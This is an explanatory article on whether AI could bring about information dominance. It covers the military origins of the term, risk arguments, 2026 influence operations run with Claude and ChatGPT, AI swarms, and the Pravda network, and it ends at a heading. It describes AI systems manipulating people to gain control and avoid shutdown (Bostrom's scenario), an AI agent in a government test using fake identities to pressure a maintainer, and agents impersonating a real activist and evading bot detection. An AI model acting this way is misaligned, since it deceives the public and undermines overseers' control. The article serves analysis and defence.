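# AI control of information flows on the internet and the possibility of information dominance

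## What information dominance means and who thinks AI could bring it about

Information dominance is a term from American military writing of the 1990s, where it meant knowing far more than an enemy while keeping the enemy ignorant. Applied to the internet, it means that one actor has lasting control over the information most people, firms and machines can get, and that rivals can neither correct nor bypass that control. The idea has become more pressing now that AI systems write news copy, choose which posts people see and answer questions that people used to look up on web pages. Researchers disagree about whether these uses of AI could give anyone such control, and about whether the damage would be limited to politics and public opinion or extend to banks, markets and trade.

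### One news item through four stages

An information flow is the path of a message from its maker to its reader. Its four stages are production, ranking, answering and carriage. A hypothetical example is the news that a crane has collapsed at a grain port and the port will stay shut for a week.

The first stage is production, as when a port official talks to a reporter, who writes four paragraphs for a news agency. Language models, programs that learn to write from huge collections of text, can now draft, shorten and translate reports like this. They can just as easily write a hundred differently worded false reports that the port has already reopened, and an image generator can supply a photograph of ships at the quay. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a second effect of synthetic media, the "liar's dividend", in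 which the existence of convincing fakes lets people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. For example, if the port authority releases a real video of the wreck, a trader who has bet on falling grain prices can call it AI-generated.

At the ranking stage, the agency's item competes with thousands of others. On a social network, a feed algorithm chooses and orders the posts each user sees, and it may put the item near the top or far down. A search engine does much the same with its list of results. Both rely on AI that companies train on user data and tune for revenue, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe. Tuning for time spent on the site favours posts that make people angry. A dull report about a crane may therefore rank below an angry post about who let it rust, even though nobody at the platform has any view about the port.

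Suppose a flour mill's buyer in another country skips the feed and the search results and asks a chatbot whether the port is open. The chatbot writes a text, called an AI answer, instead of listing sources. This is the answering stage, the newest of the four. Readers can see from a list of links that two pages disagree, but they learn this from a single answer only if it mentions the disagreement. Chatbots draw on their training text and often on pages they fetch when asked, so outsiders with no access to a chatbot can still publish pages in the hope that it will use them. This practice is called source seeding.

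Carriage is the transport of this information over cables, mobile networks and data centres. The other stages depend on it, so a government that cuts internet access stops true and false reports alike. AI plays a smaller part here, mainly in sorting traffic. Network operators use it to monitor their systems and spot intruders, and a censor can use similar pattern recognition to find what to block.

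In most countries, different companies and agencies run the different stages. A gatekeeper, meaning a company or state that people must go through to reach information, usually controls only one or two stages. If the mill's buyer distrusts the chatbot, for example, they can ring the port.

### From the battlefield to the internet

The military idea of information dominance originally concerned what adversaries know about each other, which is narrower than what the whole public knows. An early American assessment of a coming "military-technical revolution", published by the Washington think tank CSBA, defined it as a superior understanding of an adversary's "military, political, social, and economic structures", combined with the power to deny the adversary similar knowledge of one's own side. The author wanted a state to establish it in peacetime and thought it might deter an opponent who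 saw no hope of competing. He also warned that a weaker state might be willing to wreck both sides' information systems, since it depended on them less, and that two equal powers might each feel pressed to strike first.

The 1991 Gulf War drew attention to such ideas because high-technology weapons seemed to have performed so well. In their 1993 paper *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt imagined small, mobile forces with better command and information systems defeating large, dug-in armies with little loss of life. They compared the advantage to a chess game in which only one player sees the whole board. Arquilla used the phrase itself in the title of a 1994 article, "The Strategic Implications of Information Dominance".

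Martin Libicki, a senior fellow at the US National Defense University, argued that the idea of information dominance means little by itself. *Information Dominance* (Libicki, 1997) defines the term as superiority in generating, manipulating and using information, "sufficient to afford its possessors military dominance". An air force can keep another air force on the ground, but one side's power over information does not stop the other side from using its own, with a few exceptions such as jamming. Different sides also need different information. In Somalia, American forces could see objects from a great distance, but their adversaries understood the politics better. The most important knowledge, of one's own aims and the enemy's, does not come from sensors.

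Libicki also argued that an attacker rarely knows which links in a foreign information system matter or how people there reach decisions, and can hardly tell afterwards how much damage the attack did. He added that falling costs favoured the defender, because cheap computers and good software let networks spread out and route around an obstruction. That argument fits how the early internet carried data better than it fits a world in which a handful of companies rank information and answer questions for billions of people.

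Libicki seems to have anticipated this. At the end of his paper, he asked whether one country could build an information system that reflected its own outlook, induce others to adopt it, and see them neglect their own systems. A country that later wanted a different view would then need "a determined act of will", decades of work and a great deal of money. Libicki wrote that nobody knew whether this could happen, but that if it could, information dominance might one day matter far more than it does as a support to fighting. In this version, dominance comes from convenience and the slow loss of alternatives, without anyone jamming or destroying anything. That is much closer to the worry about search engines and chatbots than the chess game is.

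The US Navy formed an Information Dominance Corps in 2009 from its intelligence, oceanography, information and space specialists, according to the command history of Naval Information Forces, which is responsible for their training and equipment. *The Information Dominance Corps is Redesignated as the Information Warfare Community* (CHIPS, 2016) reported that the corps had 52,000 members when the Navy renamed it in February 2016. The renaming order, the U.S. Navy's *Information Dominance Corps Redesignated Information Warfare Community* (2016), cites the growing influence of global information systems and still lists "sufficient overmatch in command and control" among the community's aims, so it does not support reading the new name as an admission that dominance was out of reach.

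Some later military writing is more modest. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, contrasts "dominance", which suggests a decisive or lasting lead, with "information advantage", which is temporary and which both sides fight over constantly. The distinction is also useful for the internet, where people tend to call any successful deception "dominance".

*Manipulation* means changing some of the messages. For example, somebody plants a false report that the grain port has reopened, and a few hundred traders believe it until the port authority denies it. An influence operation is manipulation on a larger scale, an organised and usually covert effort to change what a target group believes or does.

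*Monopoly* means sole control of a stage in the flow of information, such as ranking. If one company runs the only search engine that people in a country use, it has a monopoly on ranking there, even if it never abuses that position. A false report and its denial may both still appear in the search results.

*Dominance* means lasting control that rivals cannot correct or bypass. In the port example, this would mean that for weeks the port authority's denial either does not reach most of the people who need it or is disregarded when it does, and they have no other practical way to find out. Monopoly can lead to dominance, but the owner of one stage may still face rivals at the other three. "Cannot" is a matter of degree here. Libicki's example of a country that needs decades and a fortune to build its own system shows roughly where the line lies, since a rival who could get round the control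 only with more time and money than anyone will spend is in much the same position as one who cannot.

### Four views of what AI could do

The boldest view is that AI could gain power by persuading people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the abilities that could let a superintelligent system gain control. Such a system might recruit human supporters, persuade its keepers to release it from confinement, or talk governments into a course of action. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes a less dramatic route that does not require superintelligence. In this route, people come to trust AI systems for facts and even for company, so controlling those systems means controlling the information people trust.

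Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out the two premises behind Bostrom's kind of scenario, which offer a reason an AI system might seek such control. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, harmful or harmless. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Influence over what people know would plausibly be another such step, because it would help with nearly any goal, including by keeping people from switching the system off. The argument depends on a system that plans over long periods and persuades far better than any human. Experiments that measure how much a chatbot changes opinions are relevant to the persuasion condition, but changing someone's answers after one conversation is much less than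 getting an institution to surrender.

Kasirzadeh calls the sudden-takeover story the decisive hypothesis and defends an accumulative one instead, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already argued for part of this. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's notion of an existential risk factor, which is something that would not itself destroy humanity's prospects but makes a catastrophe more likely or the response to it worse. A war between great powers is the usual example. They argue that feeds that reward outrage, disinformation campaigns and convincing fakes are also existential risk factors, because they damage the ability of large numbers of people to decide things together. The mechanism is clearest for pandemics, where quarantines and vaccination depend on public trust, and false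 stories about COVID-19 spread largely on social media.

Kasirzadeh extends the argument to finance and trade with a thought experiment she calls the "perfect storm". In it, fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible by 2040. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technology and financial systems and rival digital currencies. Smaller countries must join one side or risk isolation. AI-driven trading systems react to one another so fast that they can turn a fluctuation into a cascade of failures. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets already weakened by manipulation collapse, riots follow, and years of distrust hinder every attempt to restore order.

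In this scenario, an attack on the electricity supply starts the disaster. Polluted information weakens the markets beforehand and slows the repair afterwards. Everybody has lost the means of checking information, which is nearly the opposite of anyone dominating it but could hurt trade just as badly.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The second is that nobody can predict the combined effect of so many small harms. She replies that this complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring thresholds and early warning signs. Her first reply has some force, although connections can also help, since a country that loses one supplier can often find another. Her second is more a research programme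 than an answer. She acknowledges that somebody still has to build the dynamic models and validate them against historical data. Until then, the scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

Other writers worry less about what AI might do by itself than about who owns it. They think companies and governments could use AI to strengthen the control they already have. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give an example from Australia, where the government proposed a law in February 2021 to make platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search service from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement. Gatekeepers used their place at the ranking stage to bargain with an elected government, but the government had enough leverage to get a settlement, so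 the episode is evidence of monopoly power and hardly of dominance.

Many states have bought AI surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found it in every major world region and under governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Surveillance makes information easier to control, because a government that can tell who passed on a forbidden report can punish a few people and frighten the rest into silence. The worst case Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe is a repressive autocracy that becomes stable enough to last indefinitely.

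The ownership view and the accumulation view overlap more than their supporters' disagreements suggest. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify both concentration of power and "epistemic erosion", the growing difficulty of telling truth from fiction amid AI-generated content, as systemic risks. Both can emerge from the way many people and companies use AI, without any single system misbehaving.

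Some social scientists, by contrast, think the alarm about AI misinformation is overblown. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that false stories were plentiful long before language models and most people read few of them, so generating more adds to a supply that already exceeds demand. They argued that better quality would not change much either, because crude fakes already satisfy the people who want to believe them, and that there is little evidence that personalised messages are much more persuasive. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024), Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed research on what people see online and found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe that seeks it out. They also called for more research outside the United States and Western Europe,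 where evidence is scarcer.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a large volume of fakes must overwhelm public opinion. It has less to do with ownership, because the sceptics study how many false messages there are, who reads them and what effect they have, which are questions about manipulation. Someone who controls the answers that a whole country receives might only need to leave things out, without publishing a single false story. One can therefore agree with the sceptics about the production of false content and still worry about control over how information is ranked and questions are answered. The disagreement that remains is over whether people's habits in choosing what to read, which have protected most of them from fringe websites, would protect them equally from a source that they trust and use every day.

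*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) started from 1,781 documents, selected 86 and sorted the risks they describe into 13 categories. These include "Information", "Power" and "Economy", which covers instability in the financial system. The paper calls itself "purely descriptive" and does not judge whether any of the risks is plausible, so the size of the literature does not settle whether information dominance is. The paper also mentions the perfect storm scenario, but this is not independent support because Kasirzadeh is a co-author.

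### From access to disruption

Arguments about AI and information often slide from a fact about one thing, such as the number of fake accounts, to a conclusion about another, such as the fall of a government. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to the same slide in writing about extinction and ask for separate evidence at every step of a proposed path. For information dominance that harms the economy, the path has five steps:

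1. **Access.** An actor gains a hold on at least one stage, whether by owning it, giving orders to its owner, or fooling its software.
2. **Reach.** The actor's messages, or its omissions, affect a large part of the intended audience.
3. **Change.** People believe or do something that they would not have believed or done otherwise. Showing this takes a comparison, since many people who share a false story already agreed with it.
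4. **Persistence.** The change survives after rivals publish a correction.
5. **Disruption.** Finance or trade suffers: prices jump, depositors flee, shipments stop.

Every step can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt that has cleared all the earlier steps has a 70 per cent chance of clearing the next one. The chance of clearing all five is then 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. That figure would describe only one path, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist on looking at other paths before drawing a conclusion about the overall risk.

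Information dominance requires persistence, but false information can cause disruption even if people believe it only briefly. A false headline can move a share price for a few minutes before anyone denies it, and those who sell in that time still lose money. A depositor may withdraw money because of a rumour he no longer believes a week later. An event can therefore do serious financial damage without being evidence of dominance. A government may also dominate what its citizens learn for years without causing a financial crisis.

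Four kinds of actor could hold information dominance. A state can give orders to the companies that carry information, rank it and answer questions within its borders. A platform owner already controls one stage of the information flow and can openly change how it works. An outside operator, such as a foreign agency or a hired firm, owns no part of that flow and must exert influence through the content it produces. It might use an AI swarm, a set of many AI agents with lasting identities that pursue one influence goal with little human direction. The fourth is an AI system itself, but only if the people nominally in charge could no longer change what it did. As long as a company can still rewrite its chatbot's instructions, the company holds whatever influence the chatbot's answers have.

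## Influence operations run with language models in 2026

Outside operators depend on getting other people to publish and repeat their material, and language models have made that material cheap to write. Most public knowledge of how operators use the models comes from the companies that sell them. Their staff can read the prompts of suspicious accounts, ban the accounts and publish their findings. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both did so between June and October 2026.

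Both companies rate the spread of an operation on the six-step Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, wrote for the Brookings Institution. Category One material stays on one platform and in one community. Category Two material usually appears on several platforms, with no sign that real users picked it up. By Category Four established media have carried the material, by Category Five a public figure has taken it up, and Category Six covers material that leads to a policy response or calls for violence. The scale measures how far a message travelled, not whether anyone believed it.

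### Thousands of articles, few readers

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It ran roughly 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles and spread them. The agency's people registered the domains, built the software and set the political line, which changed with the customer. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and others by rewriting real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Every article had to be an exact length and contain three or four links to other pages on the site, to raise the site's search ranking.

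On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in that conflict, but it could not confirm who paid. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. It may be giving the takedown too much credit, since the sites dated from mid-2025 and the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

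Two Chinese operations did no better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", which was probably run by a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The team asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Likely fake accounts then posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. The team also used ChatGPT to write code for automating log-ins and to polish its work reports. The staff themselves chose the themes and planned how to keep their accounts from looking fake.

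The second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons against American trade policy, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Some related X accounts also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI did not say how many ChatGPT accounts it banned. It placed Tech and Tariffs in Category One, the lowest rating, and found that the data-centre campaign had not spread meaningfully either. OpenAI is an interested party, because one campaign targeted it and the other opposed data centres that it uses, but a company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would probably not have rated Tech and Tariffs so low.

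Nimmo had described the operators' difficulty in May 2024, when OpenAI published its first five cases. He said that people who can generate content will still struggle if they have no credible way to get it in front of an audience (Michigan Public, 2024). None of the five cases rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

### Borrowing an audience

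A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write scripts, briefings and posts that were meant to read like the work of a local journalist. The operator supplied the topics and the pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, and already had an audience through work with the FM station Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, founded and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. Claude also drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scoring system that the operator used to decide which staff to dismiss. The operator asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead.

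Anthropic traced all this to a single account and rated the operation Category Four, because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and a survey of 38 African countries in which radio was the most widely used source of news. Fake X accounts would therefore miss most radio listeners there. Anthropic has no figures for how many people heard the scripts or agreed with them.

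In October 2026, OpenAI exposed "Bogus Bylines", an operation from Iran that pitched articles to newspapers under the names of seven invented journalists. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, the earliest from July 2025, according to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*. The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission rules, approved the changes it suggested, and then asked it to write an email to the editor. OpenAI thought the pattern fitted a firm working for hire but could not identify the firm, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

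One of the articles reached the Port St. Joe Star, an American local paper, through PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied it with commentary for years. The publisher did not check the author's identity because he trusted the service, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

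"Dark Clark", the Russian operation in the same OpenAI report, went further with less AI-written text. Its operators used an invented woman named Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. The center's local employees conducted interviews and wrote original analyses, though Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* notes that they may not have known whom they worked for. This original work set the center apart from the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community that Russian ChatGPT users had been promoting, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute's website listed at least three experts who had never heard of it, and its research seems largely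 copied, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Fake material was a smaller part of the work, and some of it targeted moments of tension. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water in La Paz. The government denied the claim, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian account of NBC News's reporting.

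Dark Clark's operators wrote in their internal reports that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland. Because of that reaction, OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation.

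The operators' reports are generally poor evidence of success. According to KJZZ, the operators took credit for events they had not caused, so OpenAI relied on what it could find in the press. Even the confirmed part of the Peruvian story depended little on a language model. Someone impersonated an official, a school believed it, and the rest depended on the actions of a journalist and a politician. OpenAI remarked that both October operations looked much like those from the years before generative AI.

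Three of Anthropic's other cases help show that output and reach are only loosely connected. In Kenya, one person had Claude turn talking points into batches of 50 posts. An Istanbul technology company sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, and someone in rural Bangladesh automated fake news videos for supporters of the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024.

| Operation | Output | Main channel | Category | Source |
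|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and paid local influencers | One | Anthropic |
| Tech and Tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Fake X accounts | One | OpenAI |
| LKM Company | At least 8,913 articles | Its own 70 or so sites and X accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Its own accounts and site | Two | Anthropic |
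| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three | Anthropic |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio and local news outlets | Four | Anthropic |
| Bogus Bylines articles | Almost 100 articles | About a dozen established outlets | Four | Qazinform |
| Dark Clark | Forged documents, fake audio, a think tank | Schools, the press, a politician | Five | Qazinform |

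LKM published roughly 90 times as many articles as Bogus Bylines but had less impact. The pattern fits Nimmo's point, but it is suggestive at best because it rests on a handful of operations, rated by the companies that caught them.

### From managed personas to swarms

People chose the message and the outlets in all of these operations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe what could happen if software took over most of that work. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

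1. keeps persistent identities and memory,
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content,
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses,
4. needs only minimal human oversight, and
5. can work across several platforms.

In the hypothetical grain port example, a botnet, a network of automated accounts under one controller, would post "the port is open" a thousand times in nearly the same words and on a fixed schedule, and the repetition would expose it. An agent in a swarm might instead pose as a lorry driver and chat about diesel prices for months before reporting that it had just unloaded at the port. A second agent would ask it about the queue, and if a real user doubted the story, several other agents would drop that version and try another.

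Human staff can do all of this, but they are slow and expensive. Schroeder and colleagues point to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm would supposedly let one operator keep thousands of fake accounts in conversation around the clock, test variations of a message and drop the versions that fail.

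Some parts of this already exist. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who co-wrote the swarm paper, described an early example in Salon in February 2026. In mid-2023 his group found a network, which they called fox8, of more than a thousand Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. The accounts held realistic discussions with each other, which led Twitter's feed algorithm to show their posts more widely. The group's bot-detection software could not tell the accounts from people. The researchers found the network only because its programmers had failed to filter out posts in which ChatGPT refused a request and identified itself as an AI.

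A more recent case comes closer to the definition. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators shared an AI agent whose long-term memory files listed approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. They had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was that person, and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The agent sent a made-up headline to more than 30 of these contacts at once.

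This operation used persistent identities and several platforms, and its agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. But a committee approved material and managers reviewed it, so human oversight was far from minimal. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Researchers who discussed leaked GoLaxy documents on a Lawfare podcast described a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates durable personas. The documents are good evidence of the company's ambitions but weaker evidence of what its product achieved.

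By October 2026 there was still no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale. This judgement comes from Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, and it carries some weight because Schroeder also led the paper that warned about swarms. They distinguish true swarms from AI-assisted writing and centrally managed personas, and they expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. In these, local staff would provide knowledge and credibility, while models would provide volume and translation. Dark Clark closely resembles this kind of operation. Menczer's claim in Salon that swarm tactics are "already being deployed" is consistent with the lack of evidence for full swarms if he means the separate techniques, which fox8 used.

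### What fake accounts do in a simulated network

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulates deceptive accounts in an online community, because releasing thousands of them into a real one would be unethical. Truong and colleagues later revised the work as *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*. The original model has between 1,000 and 10,000 accounts, linked as in real social networks, with a few very popular accounts and many tight clusters of friends.

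At each step the program picks an account, which either posts a new message or reposts one from its short feed. Each message has a quality, which is its actual worth, and an appeal, which determines how likely accounts are to share it. If a feed holds two messages with appeals of 0.2 and 0.8, an account that reposts will pick the second 80% of the time. For messages by humans, appeal equals quality. Messages by bots have zero quality, but their appeal is at least as high as that of human messages, and the researchers could raise it.

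They then varied infiltration, roughly the share of the bots that a human follows, from 0.1% to 100%, and averaged 20 runs for each setting. The average quality of what people shared fell abruptly once infiltration passed about 1%. Above that level, the appeal of the bots' messages made little difference. Aiming the bots at popular accounts added little to their effect, and at high infiltration it did less harm than picking followers at random, because the low-quality posts piled up in a few crowded feeds and missed many ordinary users.

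The 1% figure means that the average person follows 1% of the bots, or ten if there are 1,000, not that 1% of accounts are fake. The fake accounts that OpenAI tied to Tech and Tariffs had few or no followers, so they were probably far below this threshold. Getting people to follow fake accounts is the hard part, and swarms are supposed to be good at it. Menczer reports that in a more recent simulation, his group again found infiltration to be by far the most effective tactic.

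The model leaves out a lot, including platforms removing accounts and people learning to distrust or unfollow a source. Lou and colleagues showed that with bots added, the model can reproduce a pattern found on Facebook and Twitter, where low-quality articles spread about as widely as reliable ones. Bots are therefore a possible explanation of the pattern, but others could fit too. Lou and colleagues also disclosed that they had retracted an earlier paper that explained the pattern without bots, after finding an error in the analysis.

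### Reach without a measured change of mind

Low-quality posts in a feed are only the second step on the path from access to disruption. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns. But she points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

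The company reports cannot show whether these operations change readers' views. Anthropic can read what an operator asked for and sometimes find the resulting post, but it has no comparison between people who saw the post and similar people who did not. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to field evidence. It studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after the site adopted AI. The site published more articles after the change, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. That is useful to a propagandist, but it does not show that readers' views of the world changed.

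The low ratings are only limited reassurance, because companies can report only the operations they catch, and they often catch them early or because somebody was careless. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers and edits the output properly would not appear in these reports, so successful operations could be missing from the record. The record is also biased in the other direction, because companies choose their most notable cases for publication and operators exaggerate their results to please whoever pays them.

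### When the agent is the one deceiving

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran tests in which an AI agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept its code, Business Standard reported in August. Anyone may use and copy an open-source program, but a maintainer decides which changes go into it. This maintainer rejected the agent's code.

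People have used the same trick with more success. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in March 2024, several apparently fake users complained to the maintainer of a widely used compression tool until he shared control of it, and the new co-maintainer later hid a backdoor in the code. One tired volunteer can control software that runs on many servers, so a few fake users who pressure that volunteer may achieve more than a thousand fake accounts on X.

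The agent in the British tests was far from controlling an information flow. It sought one decision from one person, who could refuse and did. To control an information flow, an AI system would have to maintain its false identities outside a test and gain access to the software that ranks posts or answers questions for millions of people. Nothing in the reported episode suggests that the agent could keep such access once the people in charge had noticed. The episode does show that a test can affect a member of the public, and that this kind of deception does not always require an operator with bad intentions.

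### Takedowns, marks and labels

Banning accounts has the clearest record of any defence. Because AI companies see an operation while its operators are still preparing it, they can sometimes act before a social network has anything to remove. They also share what they find, and OpenAI's tip about a returning user led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. But a ban is a minor setback for an operator, and the Bangladeshi one rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A ban from ChatGPT or Claude also does not remove existing websites and posts.

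Banning accounts does not stop people from using models they download and run themselves. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from the NATO-accredited research centre NATO StratCom COE, reports tests of eight leading language models, with vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%. The centre singled out open models stripped of their safety controls. OpenAI noted in June that China's strategy for covert online operations favours locally run Chinese models, and could not explain why the two groups it caught had used ChatGPT.

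Provenance marks are meant to travel with the content. For an image, the mark can be a signed record of which program made it and who edited it. For text, the generator can slightly favour certain words according to a secret rule, and a detector with the key can check whether they appear more often than chance would produce. A screenshot usually loses the signed record, and rewording weakens the pattern in the text. Operators in Anthropic's cases removed metadata before delivery and asked for prose without signs of automation. Readers can't be relied on to recognise AI content when the marks are missing. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation passed for human journalism in more than half of the cases examined.

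Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Those who use it must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

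This law could reach businesses like LKM Company, a French firm that published AI-written political news, but it fits Bogus Bylines badly. The marking duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing, which is close to what the Iranian operators used ChatGPT for. The duty to disclose AI-generated text also does not apply when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as a newspaper does. Even if an article had been perfectly labelled, readers would have learned only that a machine helped to write it, and they needed to know that its author did not exist.

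Schroeder, Cha and colleagues would therefore look for coordination between accounts, regardless of who or what wrote the posts. They propose constant monitoring of live traffic for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, public audits of the monitors, and optional "AI shields" that let users hide posts from probable swarms. Such monitoring can find signals like LKM's three-minute burst of near-identical articles. But a careful swarm would spread out its posts and imitate a real protest movement, and a detector sensitive enough to catch it might also flag the real movement. Outside researchers cannot easily test this because, as Menczer complains, they no longer have the necessary platform data.

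Digital Trends reported that after the invented journalists were exposed, some outlets took down their articles and PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI. A rule about AI would not by itself stop someone from submitting articles under an invented identity if they wrote them without AI. To prevent that, an editor has to find out who the contributor is, even when the article comes through a service the paper has trusted for years.

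## The Pravda network and the sources chatbots read

An operator who can't get an article past an editor can publish it on their own website and hope that a chatbot finds it. Researchers suspect that this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that publish thousands of articles a day and have hardly any readers. The sites publish no original articles, only translations of posts copied in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels.

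*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network, had collected 15,046,455 of the network's articles by 28 October 2026. They came from 88 websites in 47 languages, and about 18,000 more appeared each day. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

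*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) counts nearly 300 active sites in the Pravda network, over three times as many as CheckFirst. The gap may come from how each group counts subdomains, because many of the network's country editions share one web address. The two estimates of the network's 2025 output are much closer, at 6.3 million and 6.8 million articles.

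### Who the articles are for

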